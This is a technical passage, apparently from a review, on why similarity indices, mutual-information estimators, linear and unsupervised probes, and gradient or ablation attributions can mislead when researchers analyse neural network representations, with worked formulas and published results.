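If the layers have something in common, so that CKA would be c with unlimited examples, the same calculation gives (d + cn)/(d + n). At a width of 4,000, a true value of 0.25 gives a CKA of 0.85. At a fixed width, this is a bias rather than a silent failure, because a higher true value still gives a higher CKA. But when researchers compare networks of different widths, the effect of width can outweigh any difference in similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) proved in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that, for a simple model of partly shared activations,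 CKA tends to 1 as width grows and the number of examples stays fixed, however small the shared part is.

Murphy and colleagues found this effect in real data when they compared two image classifiers with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. CKA rose from the early layers to the later ones, even after they shuffled the recordings so that each was paired with the wrong picture. For magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields, the shuffled and unshuffled scores were equal. Without the shuffled control, a researcher could have concluded that the later layers were more like the brain.

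The diagonal causes the drift, so debiased CKA leaves it out and adjusts for the centering. In the same comparison, debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled recordings. For the correctly matched recordings, it was slightly positive with functional MRI and still zero with magnetoencephalography.

### Calibrating a score with shuffled data

Debiasing needs a separate formula for each index. Gröger and colleagues describe a calibration that works for any index with a known maximum, here taken to be 1:

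1. Compute the score s.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that examples no longer match, and compute the score again. Do this at least 200 times.
3. Find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

In the example above, τ would be just over 0.80. The reading of 0.85 becomes roughly 0.05/0.20, or 0.25, which is the true value.

Calibration must also account for how researchers choose which layers to compare. They often try every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two models with 30 layers each have 900 pairs, and the highest of 900 chance scores is well above the average, so deeper models look more alike simply because they have more pairs to search. Researchers can correct this by applying the same shuffle to every layer, finding the highest score again, and setting τ from the maxima of repeated shuffles. Calibrating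 each pair separately and then taking the highest result does not remove the inflation.

The method assumes that examples are interchangeable. If they come in groups, such as several frames from each video, the shuffles have to preserve the grouping.

### Do models converge as they improve?

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even when one network processes images and another processes text. More capable models are usually wider and deeper, so raw similarity scores would tend to rise even if the hypothesis were false.

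In February 2026 Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis with 1,024 images and their texts, using 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models, before and after calibration. The Procrustes figures come from 48 pairings.

| Index | What it compares | Raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
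| Linear CKA | All pairwise dot products | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | The same, without the diagonal | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | Positions after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbors | Which ten examples are closest to each example | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Most of the evidence that models converge in their overall geometry disappeared, but the evidence that they increasingly agree on which examples are close neighbors remained almost unchanged. Debiasing alone left a correlation of 0.65, probably because it does not correct for the search over layers. The nearest-neighbor index needed little calibration because unrelated networks of any width share, on average, a fraction k/(n − 1) of each example's k nearest neighbors, which is about 0.01 here.

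After calibration, all 204 model pairings still scored above chance on both CKA and the nearest-neighbor index, but CKA scores no longer rose with model capability.

Agreement about neighbors did not extend to exact distances. A version of CKA that gives weight only to very close examples returned raw scores near 1.0, but for most pairings these were no higher than chance, because the shuffled scores were also near 1.0. The same problem can also affect tests that project one direction onto a set of others.

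### Too few neurons

Sampling too few neurons has the opposite effect. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, showed that debiased CKA then comes out too low. On average, the true value is multiplied by about

1 / √[(1 + (γ₁ − 1)/Q₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/Q₂)]

where Q is the number of neurons sampled from each population and γ is the effective number of dimensions that the population's activity occupies. If two perfectly aligned populations each have γ = 300, sampling 200 neurons from each gives a score of about 0.40 instead of 1. Sampling 20 neurons gives 0.06, which looks like evidence that the populations have almost nothing in common.

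The error comes from the denominator, which compares each sample of neurons with itself. This comparison pairs every neuron with itself as well as with the others, which makes the denominator too large. Chun and colleagues' estimator leaves out these self-pairings. The problem matters most for brain recordings, which capture a small fraction of the neurons in a region, whereas researchers can usually record a whole layer of an artificial network.

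Shuffling the examples does not help here, because the shuffled scores of debiased CKA are already close to zero and calibrating against them barely changes the 0.40. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, raise the same objection to shuffled baselines and show that no estimator of CKA can be unbiased. They study a related distance whose square has an unbiased estimator. The estimator's error shrinks in proportion to 1/M + 1/N for M inputs and N neurons, however complex the inputs are.

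### How much mutual information a sample can guarantee

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero only if the two are independent, so it captures nonlinear dependence as well as linear. Its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits, when it is calculated with natural logarithms.

A cautious researcher might want a lower bound, a figure that the true mutual information almost certainly exceeds. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that such a guarantee can never be large. Take any method that computes a figure from N samples, and suppose that for every possible distribution this figure is at or below the true value at least 99% of the time. Then, whatever the data, with N at least 50, the figure is at most

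2 ln N + 5

at least 96% of the time. With a million samples, the limit is 32.6 nats. Guaranteeing 100 nats would take about 4 × 10²⁰ samples.

The proof relies on how rarely values repeat. Given a variable with a vast number of possible values, we can construct a second variable by keeping the kN² most common values, for some fixed k, and replacing the rest with kN² new, equally likely values. Hardly any of the new values will appear twice among N draws, so the pattern of repeats looks the same for both variables. But the second variable's entropy, its total uncertainty, is at most the logarithm of its number of values, or 2 ln N plus a constant. A method that reliably avoids overestimating entropy must therefore keep its estimate for the second variable within that limit. Since the method cannot distinguish the two variables, its estimate for the first has the same limit. The limit also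 applies to mutual information, which for such variables never exceeds the entropy of either one.

### The ln K cap

InfoNCE, a popular estimator, has a lower ceiling. It trains a classifier on batches of K matched pairs to pick each y's partner from the K x's in the batch. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) shows that the estimate equals ln K minus the classifier's average loss. The loss cannot be negative, so the estimate cannot exceed ln K. With K = 512, it is at most 6.24 nats, even if the true value is 20.

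McAllester and Stratos tested several estimators on simulated data with known mutual information, in batches of 128, for which ln K is 4.85:

| True value (nats) | InfoNCE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

The last column shows the paper's own alternative, which estimates two entropies separately and subtracts one from the other. It can err in either direction, so its estimate is neither a guaranteed upper bound nor a guaranteed lower bound. The paper tuned every estimator using the true answer, which a researcher would not have in practice. On real data, the alternative gave 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and −2.4 bits for shuffled pairs, for which the true value is zero.

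The first row shows that InfoNCE can fall short even when the true value is below the cap. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, proved that if the true value is I, the expected estimate is at most

I − ln[(e^I − 1)/K + 1]

With K = 512, the highest possible reading is 4.75 nats for a true value of 5, 5.86 for 7, 6.22 for 10 and 6.24 for 20. A reading of 6.2 is still evidence that the two quantities share at least about 6 nats, but it barely distinguishes a true value of 10 from one of 20, because the highest possible readings for those values differ by only 0.02.

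Several checks can reveal a capped reading:

- Compare the reading with ln K in the same units. In bits, the cap for K = 512 is 9.
- Double K, retrain and see whether the reading rises. At the cap it rises by ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the true value is 2 nats, the highest possible reading rises by less than 0.01.
- Look at the classifier's loss. If it is close to zero, the classifier almost always finds the right partner, and a stronger dependence could not improve the score.
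- Run the estimator on simulated data whose mutual information is above the reading. For d independent pairs of normal variables with correlation ρ, the true value is −(d/2) ln(1 − ρ²).

Switching to another estimator can remove the cap but may introduce other errors. In *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019), Poole, Ozair and colleagues found that one alternative has no bias under ideal conditions, but its estimates vary widely when the mutual information is large and the batch is small. Ryu and colleagues instead modify InfoNCE by adding batches that contain no true partner, along with a "none of these" answer. This determines the scale of the classifier's scores, so researchers can calculate mutual information from the scores rather than from the loss. In their tests, this greatly reduced the bias while keeping the variance low.

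According to *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025), there are no accepted tests for detecting when neural-network estimators of mutual information fail. The paper shows that these estimators can be reliable if a small number of hidden dimensions account for the dependence between the two variables. For simulated data of this kind with 500 dimensions, as few as 256 samples were enough. This is consistent with McAllester and Stratos's theorem, which covers only methods that make no assumptions about the distribution.

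## When does a failed probe mean the information is absent?

When a probe cannot predict a property from a network's activations, either the activations do not contain the information or the probe missed it. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) calculated how much data a researcher needs to rule out a miss. They studied linear probes used to detect social bias in language models, for example by separating sentences about men from sentences about women.

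A probe's AUROC is how often it ranks a positive case above a negative one. Suppose an auditor probes one model for gender information three times. On matched pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", the AUROC is 1.0. On ordinary text, where about seven in ten sentences mention no gender, it is 0.70. On a hundred sentences with even fewer mentions, it is 0.55, well within the range of chance. The model is the same each time, so the last result cannot show that the model contains no information about gender.

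### A law for the best possible AUC

In Hai and Li's model, every text has one of two labels, + or −. A fraction α of the texts are marked, meaning that they contain a word such as "man" or "woman" that reveals the label. The rest are neutral, and their labels have nothing to do with their content. The activations of marked texts form two Gaussian (bell-shaped) clusters with centers μ₊ and μ₋. Neutral texts form a third cluster halfway between them. All three clusters have the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely activations spread in each direction. The separation s is the distance between the two marked clusters, in standard deviations, along the direction that separates them best:

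s² = (μ₊ − μ₋)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₊ − μ₋)

The best linear probe scores each text by its position along this direction. On average, marked texts score s/2 or −s/2, depending on their label, and neutral texts score 0. To calculate the AUC, draw one text with each label:

- With probability α², both are marked. Their average scores differ by s, so the + text scores higher with probability Φ(s/√2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.
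- With probability 2α(1 − α), only one is marked. The difference is s/2, and the probability is Φ(s/(2√2)).
- With probability (1 − α)², neither is marked, and the order is a coin flip.

Together, these cases give

AUC_max(α) = α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

For s = 2, this is 0.92 if every text is marked but only 0.65 if 30% are. Under the model's assumptions, no classifier can do better, even a nonlinear one, because the odds that a text has the label + always rise with this score.

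### The detection threshold

If the scores contain no information about the labels, the AUC on n held-out texts, half with each label, averages 0.5. Its standard deviation σ₀ is about 1/√(3n), or 0.058 for 100 texts. A researcher who accepts a false-positive rate of δ reports a signal when the AUC exceeds 0.5 + z₁₋δσ₀, where z_q is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability q. For the test to miss a real signal with a probability of at most γ, the true AUC must be higher still:

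AUC_max(α) − ½ ≥ (z₁₋δ + z₁₋γ) σ₀

When the signal is weak, the left side is about αs/(2√π). Solving for α gives the smallest marked fraction that the test can reliably detect:

α*(n) ≈ 2.05 (z₁₋δ + z₁₋γ) / (s√n)

With 5% false positives and 80% power, the two z values are 1.645 and 0.842. For s = 2, the threshold is then about 0.25 with 100 texts and 0.06 with 1,600, since 16 times as many texts divide it by four. The formula is an approximation, however, and solving the exact condition gives higher values:

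| s | n | α* from the formula | α* from the exact condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 300 | 0.015 | 0.087 |

If only 20 of the 100 texts are marked, the power is about 53%, so the test would miss the signal almost half the time. The last row shows that the formula is far too optimistic when s is large. Separating the clusters further no longer helps there, because the neutral texts limit the AUC. For this case, Hai and Li give another approximation, (z₁₋δ + z₁₋γ)/√(3n), which does not depend on s.

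### Tests on six language models

Hai and Li tested the law on BERT-base, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and four sizes of GPT-2. For each of gender, race, religion and age, they wrote 340 pairs of sentences that differ only in the marker, and 680 neutral sentences that use "person" or "individual" in the same contexts. They gave the neutral sentences random labels and varied α by changing the mixture.

When all the sentences were marked, the AUC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and dimension. When 30% of 300 sentences were marked, it fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, below the law's maximum of about 0.755. Hai and Li measured s once for each combination, on marked sentences alone, and used it to predict the AUC at nine values of α. The average error was 0.015 for the median combination and 0.048 for the worst.

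These results confirm that neutral texts dilute the signal as predicted, but they hardly test the role of s. Since s was at least 8.3 in every combination, the law reduces to ½ + α(2 − α)/2, which depends only on α, the fraction that the experimenters chose. Hai and Li tested the role of s on simulated clusters that were built to satisfy the theory's assumptions, and there the law was accurate to within 0.006 in 35 settings.

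The large separations are also why a near-perfect AUC on matched pairs reveals little about s. Once s reaches 4, Φ(s/√2) is above 0.997. Qwen on gender, with s of about 8, and the largest GPT-2 on age, with s of about 40, both scored 1.000. These scores show that the information is present, but not which model separates the groups more widely. When another language model reworded the sentences to sound more natural, s fell by about half or more. For Qwen on gender, it fell from 8.3 to 2.8, but the AUC was still 0.984.

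A trained probe also needs more data than the threshold implies, because the theory assumes that the researcher already knows the best direction. In the simulations, trained probes reached 50% power only when the marked fraction was 2 to 2.5 times the predicted value. According to the formula, they would need four to six times as many texts to reach that power at the predicted fraction.

Probes can also give false positives. Researchers often use cross-validation, which trains a probe on part of the data, scores the rest, and rotates until every text has a score. Hai and Li ran their whole procedure on pure noise. When they treated five reshufflings of the same texts as independent, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% had an actual rate of 22% to 37%. When they averaged the five instead, the rate was still 7% to 11%. They corrected this by multiplying σ₀ by 1.4, which roughly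 doubles the number of texts an audit needs.

### What if the clusters are not Gaussian?

The false-positive rate does not depend on the shape of the clusters. If labels are unrelated to scores, the distribution of the AUC depends only on the number of texts with each label, provided the texts are independent and no scores tie. The power does depend on the shape, and some departures from the model matter much more than others. The exact threshold for s = 2 and n = 100, which is 0.29 in the Gaussian case, is a convenient test:

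- If the scores follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails but the same variance, the threshold is 0.27.
- If the neutral cluster sits on top of one of the marked clusters instead of halfway between them, it is 0.34. In 22 of Hai and Li's 24 combinations, the neutral cluster was closer to the midpoint than this.
- If the two marked clusters have the same center but different spreads, no threshold exists. The AUC of a linear probe stays at 0.5 however many texts the researcher collects.

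The third case is a true silent failure. Suppose the activations vary along a single direction and both groups have the same center, but one group's standard deviation is three times the other's. A probe that scores each text by its distance from that center would have an AUC of 0.80. The theory's claim that nonlinear probes cannot do better is false here because it requires equal covariances.

Neutral texts may also contain information about the label. Hai and Li labeled neutral sentences about professions by whether men or women dominate the profession. Gender probes trained only on marked sentences predicted these labels with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87. When the labels of neutral texts followed the stereotype 75% of the time, the AUC leveled off between 0.64 and 0.69 as α shrank and no longer fell to 0.5. An auditor who counts only explicit markers would then underestimate how much information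 about the label the texts contain.

### Control tasks and power

Controls for probes originally addressed the opposite problem, a probe that succeeds for the wrong reason. With 300 sentences and 768 neurons, a linear probe can usually fit any labels on its training data, even random ones. If the same words recur in the test data, it may also score well there because it memorized each word's label. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. A control task assigns each word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears, and the researcher trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. If selectivity is low, the probe's success may come from memorization rather than from what the network represents.

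A control task cannot validate a null result. A probe that fails on both the target task and the control task has a selectivity of about zero, whether the information is absent or the sample is too small. As Hai and Li point out, a null result needs a power analysis. The researcher chooses the smallest separation that would matter, counts the marked texts and calculates how many texts the test requires. To detect s = 2 with 80% power when 10% of the texts are marked, the exact condition requires about 790 held-out texts, or 1,550 with the correction for cross-validation. An audit with fewer texts that finds nothing should report that it was underpowered, not that the model is unbiased.

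This calculation needs s and α, which may both be hard to obtain. Estimating s from the same small sample can give a value that is far too high. With 768 dimensions, 300 examples and a true separation of zero, the usual estimate was 3.24, while a version that estimates the difference between the groups separately on each half of the data gave 0.50. α is easy to count when words such as "man" and "woman" mark the property, but for a property such as deception, which has no list of telltale words, α is also a guess.

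### What a linear probe misses

More data do not help if the network encodes the information in a form that a linear probe cannot read. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case, a network trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes trained to tell black pieces from white ones were only 62% to 75% accurate. When Nanda and colleagues instead trained them to tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's, accuracy rose to 99%. A black piece belongs to the current player on black's turns and to the opponent on white's, so the direction that marks black pieces reverses with every move. A nonlinear probe could identify a piece's color by combining ownership with whose turn it is, but with the new labels a linear probe was enough.

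Other encodings are geometrically nonlinear. Lee and colleagues list networks that represent days of the week as points on a circle, numbers as a spiral, and a word's position in a text as concentric rings. No straight cut can separate an inner ring from an outer one, but a probe that measures distance from the center can.

Curvature weakens a linear probe more gradually. Suppose activations lie on a sphere of radius R, and the two groups are far apart along its surface. A linear probe measures the straight-line distance between them, which cannot exceed 2R. If σ_w is the standard deviation of the noise along that line, Hai and Li show that the AUC is at most about Φ(√2·R/σ_w), which is 0.92 when σ_w = R. A probe that follows the surface could do better in principle, but only if the noise also stays on the surface. In simulations with noise in every direction, even a detector given the exact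 sphere scored 0.934, compared with 0.933 for the linear probe.

A more flexible probe can also make a null result less informative, because it needs more data to train. Hai and Li compared three kinds of probe on real activations in 72 settings, each with 300 sentences. The linear probe detected the signal in 69 settings, a small neural network in 53, and a support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel in 46. The neural network beat the linear probe by more than 0.005 in only four settings, and by at most 0.035.

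No probe can recover information that an earlier step has discarded. Mahran (2026) states the general rule in *What Lies Beyond Perception*. Let φ(x) be a network's representation of input x, and p the probe. If p(φ(x₁)) and p(φ(x₂)) differ, the representations must differ too, but if the probe's outputs are equal, the network may still distinguish the two inputs. Every linear probe gives many different activations the same score. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, an activation can move in 4,095 perpendicular directions without changing the score. A differently trained probe may separate activations that the first one scored the same.

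But Mahran also proves that when two inputs are merged into the same value, anything computed from that value must be the same for both. For example, Hai and Li average each text's activations over all its tokens. If two texts have the same average, no probe trained on averages can tell them apart, however flexible it is. The remedy is to read the network somewhere else, such as at individual tokens or in another layer, although a test has little chance of succeeding at some token positions. On diluted data, choosing the best layer instead of the last one raised Hai and Li's AUC by 0.009 to 0.060. A probe can therefore show that a distinction is absent from a representation only if it discards none of that representation. Even then, the distinction may exist elsewhere in the network.

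### Contrast-consistent search

A probe that learns without labels can fail even when a linear direction for the answer exists and data are plentiful. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out what a model represents as true even when humans don't know the answer. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), works as follows:

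1. Write each yes-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record the model's activations for both versions.
2. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version, and likewise for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word.
3. Train a linear probe that gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, by minimizing

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

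averaged over all questions. The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. On its own, it has a degenerate solution: a probe that gives 0.5 to every statement satisfies it perfectly and contains no information. The second term removes this solution by rewarding confidence, so the constant 0.5 now has a loss of 0.25, while a probe that answers 1 and 0 has a loss of zero.

Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted so that "yes" and "no" were equally common, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The loss does not determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues reported the better of the two readings. This slightly raises the score of a useless probe, from 50% to about 52% on 400 independent questions.

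A low loss does not show that the probe has found truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-no feature of the questions can achieve a loss of zero. Let h be such a feature, with a value of 0 or 1 for each question. A probe that sets p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms of the loss zero, whatever h means. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to see what training finds.

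Researchers asked the model Chinchilla-70B whether film reviews were positive, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many probes instead predicted the random word with 100% accuracy. In a more realistic test, the prompt included the opinion of an expert called Alice, again chosen at random, and the probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment. In every pair of prompts, one version agrees with Alice and the other does not, so agreement with Alice is as consistent across pairs as truth is.

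The random words are more puzzling, because the same word appears in both versions of a question and should cancel out. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggest that the network also represents combinations of the word and the answer, which do differ between the versions. To correct for this, they group similar questions and subtract the averages within each group. With Mistral-7B, this raised CCS's accuracy on the distracting prompts from 0.53 to 0.77, while a probe trained with labels scored 0.94.

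### Unsupervised probes since 2025

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) replaces the probe with a search for a set of true-false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. This method was right on 77% of mathematics solutions, compared with 67% for CCS, and on 91% of a set of questions about common misconceptions, compared with 63%. CCS did worse even when using its best layer.

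Better benchmark scores may not carry over to harder conditions. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested CCS and other methods that use no labels or only labels from easier tasks. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. When the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods tracked political leaning more closely than truth. The methods were also about as confident about political opinions, which have no correct answer, as about mathematics.

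The harm from unbalanced training data was less predictable. CCS performed worse when every mathematics solution in its training data was correct, but not when every solution was wrong. As Canavan and colleagues observe, people need these methods most where no labels exist to test them, so a failure there may go unnoticed.

One check that does not need labels comes from *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025). The paper showed that the confidence term in CCS not only removes the degenerate solution but also pulls the probe towards directions along which activations vary widely, which often, but not always, include truth. When Schouten and Bloem dropped the term and blocked the degenerate solution in other ways, accuracy fell to between 58% and 74% on five datasets where CCS had scored 87% to 100%.

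Schouten and Bloem then replaced the training procedure with an eigenvalue calculation that ranks directions by how strongly the two versions of each question contrast along them. If one eigenvalue stands out, the data isolate a single feature. If several are similar, the data don't single out one feature, and in these cases CCS gave different results from one random start to the next. On COPA, a dataset about causes and effects, the top direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second direction predicted the correct answer 70% of the time, while CCS ranged from 51% to 68%. They had to read the examples with the most extreme scores to identify the top direction, because eigenvalues don't show what a direction represents. A single dominant eigenvalue could just as well correspond to Alice's opinion as to the correct answer.

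## Why can gradients and ablations report zero for a component that matters?

A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information it detects. Researchers test this with gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change, and ablations, which measure how it responds to a large one. Both can return exactly zero for a component the output depends on.

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate the problem with a network of two inputs and one output:

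y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output therefore rises with the sum of the inputs until the sum reaches 1, and then stays at 1. When both inputs are 1:

- Both gradients are 0, because the sum is 2 and a tiny change cannot bring it below 1.
- Setting x₁ to 0 leaves y at 1, and so does setting x₂ to 0.
- Setting both to 0 takes y from 1 to 0.

A network that ignores its inputs and always returns 1 would give the same zeros for the gradients and the single ablations. For the question of whether y depends on x₁ at all, these two measurements are therefore uninformative here, although each number is correct. The cause is saturation: the output has reached its ceiling, with room to spare. (Zero gradients can also make an attack on a network fail, so that the network looks robust.)

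In a trained network, nobody knows for certain which inputs matter, so a wrong zero is hard to spot. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, avoided this problem by setting the weights of small networks by hand. One network reports whether a string contains certain pairs of letters in order, such as an "a" with a "b" somewhere after it. In the string "aacb", both a's and the b matter, but the c does not. Removing one "a" leaves the other, so the answer stays the same, as in the example above. In at least one version of the network, the heatmaps for this string either highlighted the "c" or missed an "a". All five attribution methods Hao tested produced wrong heatmaps, although every network solved its task perfectly.

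### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Integrated gradients gets around a flat region by averaging gradients along a path. The user chooses a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and the method moves in a straight line from x′ to the real input x. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) defines the score of input j as

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

which is the distance that input j travels times its average gradient along the way. In the running example with a baseline of zero, both inputs equal α along the path. Each gradient is 1 until α reaches ½ and 0 after that, so the average is 0.5 and each input scores 0.5. The scores add up to the difference between the outputs at x and x′, here 1. This property is called completeness.

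DeepLIFT, proposed by Shrikumar and colleagues, gives the same scores without an integral. It compares each neuron's value with its value at the baseline. Between the baseline and the real input, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0. DeepLIFT divides the change in output by the change in input and uses the result, ½, in place of the gradient, which is 0 at the real input.

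Both methods depend on the baseline. Integrated gradients gives these scores for the same network at the same input:

| Baseline (x₁, x₂) | y at the baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With the last two baselines, y is 1 along the whole path, so every gradient there is zero. A researcher could easily get a baseline like (0, 1) by drawing baselines from real data in which at least one of the two inputs is usually on.

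Integrated gradients can also return zero when the baseline seems sensible:

- An input that equals its baseline value always scores 0. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets no credit, even if the network relies on that pixel being dark.
- If y is the smaller of two inputs, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, then x₂ is the smaller one along the whole path from zero. It scores 1 and x₁ scores 0, yet setting x₁ to 0 takes y from 1 to 0. Shrikumar and colleagues found the same fault in the simpler version of DeepLIFT. Here a single ablation gives the better answer.
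- The output under study may be constant. Another of Hao's networks answers "true" if a string has more a's than b's. It compares a score for "true" with a fixed score for "false", so every letter scores 0 when the user asks for an explanation of "false".
- A computer replaces the integral with a sum over a few points. If the output jumps from 0 to 1 between α = 0.52 and α = 0.53, and the program evaluates the gradient at 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1, then all 20 gradients are zero.

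Shapley values average an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could switch from their baseline values to their real ones. They give each input 0.5 both in the running example and when y is the smaller of two inputs. However, the number of orders grows so fast that large models need approximations, and the results depend on the baseline. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every attribution method relies on such assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

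Another proposed remedy is to add second derivatives. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, point out that a language model's gradient can be zero for a word even though a larger change to that word would alter the prediction. They tested attribution methods on texts that joined an irrelevant story to a passage containing the answer to a question. Integrated gradients put more weight on the story in all four models, while HETA put more weight on the passage. But second derivatives alone cannot solve the problem, because they are also zero where the function is flat, as in the running example. HETA also masks each word and measures how the prediction changes, which can reveal an effect when both derivatives are zero.

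### Attribution patching

Patching, which swaps in a component's activation from another prompt, needs a separate run of the model for each component. According to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, Chinchilla-70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward run:

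estimated effect = (a_other − a) · ∂L/∂a

Here a is the component's activation on the original prompt, a_other is its activation on the other prompt, and L is the measure of the model's output. The estimate extends the slope at a in a straight line to a_other, so it is accurate only if L changes roughly linearly between the two.

Attention often breaks this assumption. Language models use attention to move information between positions in a text. The dot product of one position's query vector and another's key vector gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the positions' value vectors. If there are two positions and the first scores g higher than the second, the weight on the first is 1/(1 + e^(−g)).

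Suppose patching a key moves g from 10 to −10. The weight falls from 0.99995 to 0.00005, which reverses what the model attends to. But the slope at g = 10 is only 0.000045, and multiplying it by the distance of 20 gives an estimated fall of 0.0009. The estimate is about 1,100 times too small. It gets worse as attention becomes more concentrated:

| Change in g | Actual fall in the weight | Linear estimate |
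|---|---|---|
| 2 to −2 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 5 to −5 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| 10 to −10 | 1.00 | 0.0009 |

Only keys and queries pass through the softmax, so value vectors do not have this problem. When Kramár and colleagues compared the estimates with real patching in Pythia-12B, many of the components whose importance the estimates missed were keys and queries.

Their 2024 correction combines the new query with the old keys, or the new key with the old queries, and recomputes the softmax exactly to get the new attention weights. It then multiplies the change in those weights by the gradient with respect to them. Doing this for all keys and queries takes less compute in total than two extra forward passes.

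A gradient-based estimate can also be close to zero because a component's direct and indirect effects cancel. For example, a component might raise the output by 1.0 directly and lower it by 0.9 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.1. If the linear estimate overstates the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total is almost zero. One correction is to block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates, so that the two effects do not cancel every time.

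The method with both corrections is called AtP\*. Among attention components, the softmax correction produced most of the improvement. The second correction recovered a few neurons with large effects, but mattered less when researchers averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to be specific to one prompt. Both corrections bring the estimate closer to the result of patching one component at a time. They do not help when that result is itself zero, as it is for each input of the running example.

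### Attention self-repair

In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) showed that attention produces such zeros by itself. In their example, three positions have attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. Removing the first score moves its weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. The output falls to 0 only if both scores are removed. They compare this to Judea Pearl's example of two soldiers who shoot a prisoner at the same time, because stopping only one of them would not save him.

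The proof that the gradient vanishes takes one line of calculus. Let aⱼ be the attention score of position j, sⱼ its weight, and gⱼ the gradient of the model's output z with respect to that weight. Differentiating the softmax gives

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ)

Each term in the sum is small if position k has little weight or if positions j and k contribute equally. If all the positions with substantial weight contribute equally, every term is small, even if the output depends heavily on those positions together. In the example, the gradient for the first score is 0.5 × (0.5 × 0 + 0 × 1) = 0.

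This differs from the saturation that Kramár and colleagues corrected. The softmax is steepest at a weight of 0.5, so it is not saturated here. Recomputing it exactly would still give an effect of zero, because removing one score leaves the output unchanged.

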